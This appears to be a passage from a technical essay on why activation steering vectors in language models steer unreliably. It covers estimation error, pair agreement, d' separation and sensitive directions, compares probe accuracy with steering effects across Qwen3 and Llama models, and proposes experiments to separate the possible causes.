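A steering vector can be estimated precisely and still steer unreliably. Braun and colleagues used 250 examples per vector. Vectors computed from different random samples of 200 or more examples had cosine similarities above 0.99, so there was almost no estimation error, but their vectors still moved about a third of test questions the wrong way.

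Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the final vector and the activation difference of each pair. When it is low, the pairs differ in inconsistent ways, and their average describes few of them well. The other measurement is how well the two groups separate along the vector, which Braun calculates as

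d' = |difference between the group means| / √(average of the two variances).

This is the same kind of measure as d' in signal detection theory. If the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a cut-off midway between their means has an accuracy of Φ(d'/2), so a probe with 68% accuracy corresponds to a d' of only about 0.94. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d' had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer the wrong way. Braun computes d' on the same examples that produced the vector, which exaggerates the separation, but this applies to all 36 behaviours, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

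These results support a version of the weak-probe argument. But if the groups overlap because the behaviour doesn't correspond to any single direction, collecting more examples wouldn't help. Braun suspects this is true of many of the unreliable behaviours, though a correlation across 36 sets of questions in one model can't confirm it.

Small errors in a vector can also have large effects if they lie in sensitive directions. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this sensitivity in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. If *L* is a loss that is low when the model shows the intended behaviour, a small change *u* to the steering vector *v* changes it by approximately

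L(v + u) − L(v) ≈ g·u + ½ uᵀHu,

where *g* is the gradient and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. In a few directions, *H* is so large that a small change has a strong and erratic effect.

The 15 most sensitive directions accounted for 1% to 5% of the squared length of a typical steering vector, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector. Removing this part barely changed the vector, whose cosine with the original was at least 0.974, but it improved the models' text in all 25 conditions tested. A vector can therefore have a high cosine with the right direction and still contain the errors that matter most. However, Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely. Some of what Azizi and colleagues removed may have been ordinary estimation error that more pairs would have reduced.

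A poor steering vector may still change behaviour, because the part that points in the wrong direction may affect something else. If steering has no detectable effect on the intended measure but greatly changes the length or layout of responses, a poor vector would explain this better than steering that was too weak.

### Separating the possible causes

Steering can fail for at least four reasons: the model has no signal for the property, the signal isn't linear, the researcher has estimated its direction poorly, or the push is too small relative to the magnitude of the activations. Two properties that Li and colleagues studied, computational effort and audience expertise, help distinguish these reasons. A higher score means a briefer answer for computational effort and more technical language for audience expertise. The table compares how steering and changing the prompt's prefix affect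 each score.

| Model | Effort: probe accuracy | Effort: prefix | Effort: steering | Audience: probe accuracy | Audience: prefix | Audience: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.68 | +1.76 | +0.27 | 0.55 | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | +4.94 | −0.14 | 0.83 | +2.00 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | +4.79 | +0.44 | 0.99 | +1.82 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | +7.24 | +1.13 | 1.00 | +2.95 | −0.50 |
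| Llama 4 Scout | 0.86 | +2.04 | −0.63 | 0.43 | +0.28 | 0.00 |

In Qwen3-0.6B, the effort probe was no more accurate than the one for self-assessed capability, but Li and colleagues count effort as steerable. Replies became shorter at each step, though only from 290 words to 283, so a weak probe doesn't rule out an effect. The score for self-assessed capability also rose by 0.14, which is enough to count as steerable under their rule. Steering had about the same effect on both properties as a share of the prefix's effect (15% for effort and 17% for self-assessed capability). The share for effort was 16% in Qwen3-235B, so the largest model seems to have responded more strongly mainly because its style is more changeable in general.

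The smallest model must have carried information about the prefix forward in some form, because the prompt states the prefix in plain words and changing it altered the replies. A missing signal therefore can't explain the model's weak response to capability steering. The activation at the last token may hold little of that information, since the model can attend to the prefix as it generates the reply.

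Audience expertise looks like the opposite case, because its probe was accurate but steering had almost no effect in the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models. Li and colleagues conclude that models can represent this property without acting on it, which would be a fifth reason for failure. They call the property inert, but that doesn't fit Qwen3-235B, where the score moved by 0.50 in the wrong direction. They also trained this probe on exam questions from many subjects, where an expert reader might expect technical terms. The steering test was unfavourable because it used GSM8K's school arithmetic, which offers few chances to use such terms.

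The push may also have been too small. The audience probes worked best at layer 18 of Qwen3-14B and layer 31 of Qwen3-30B, while several other probes came from much earlier layers. Activations usually grow longer as successive layers add to them, so a vector of length 1 is a weaker push relative to the activations in later layers. But this explanation may predict stronger steering in smaller models, the opposite of the difference it would need to explain. The same push is about 2.2 times stronger relative to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B than to those of Qwen3-14B, if individual coordinates are about the same size in both models.

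A few inexpensive experiments on the smallest model would distinguish most of these causes. GSM8K has enough questions to increase the training set from 160 to 1,600 prompts per group, which in the idealised case would raise the probe's accuracy from 0.68 to about 0.80. If accuracy stayed at 0.68, estimation error would be an unlikely explanation. A flexible classifier trained on the same larger set could then test for a non-linear signal.

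Researchers could also split the original training data in half and compare the vectors from the two halves. In the idealised case, the cosine between them would be only about 0.13, so a much higher value would mean the vector is better than its probe accuracy suggests. Finally, they could set α as a fraction of the distance between the group means and increase it until the text deteriorates, using random vectors of the same length for comparison. If a stable vector still had no effect at any of these strengths, the weak-probe argument would no longer explain the failure.
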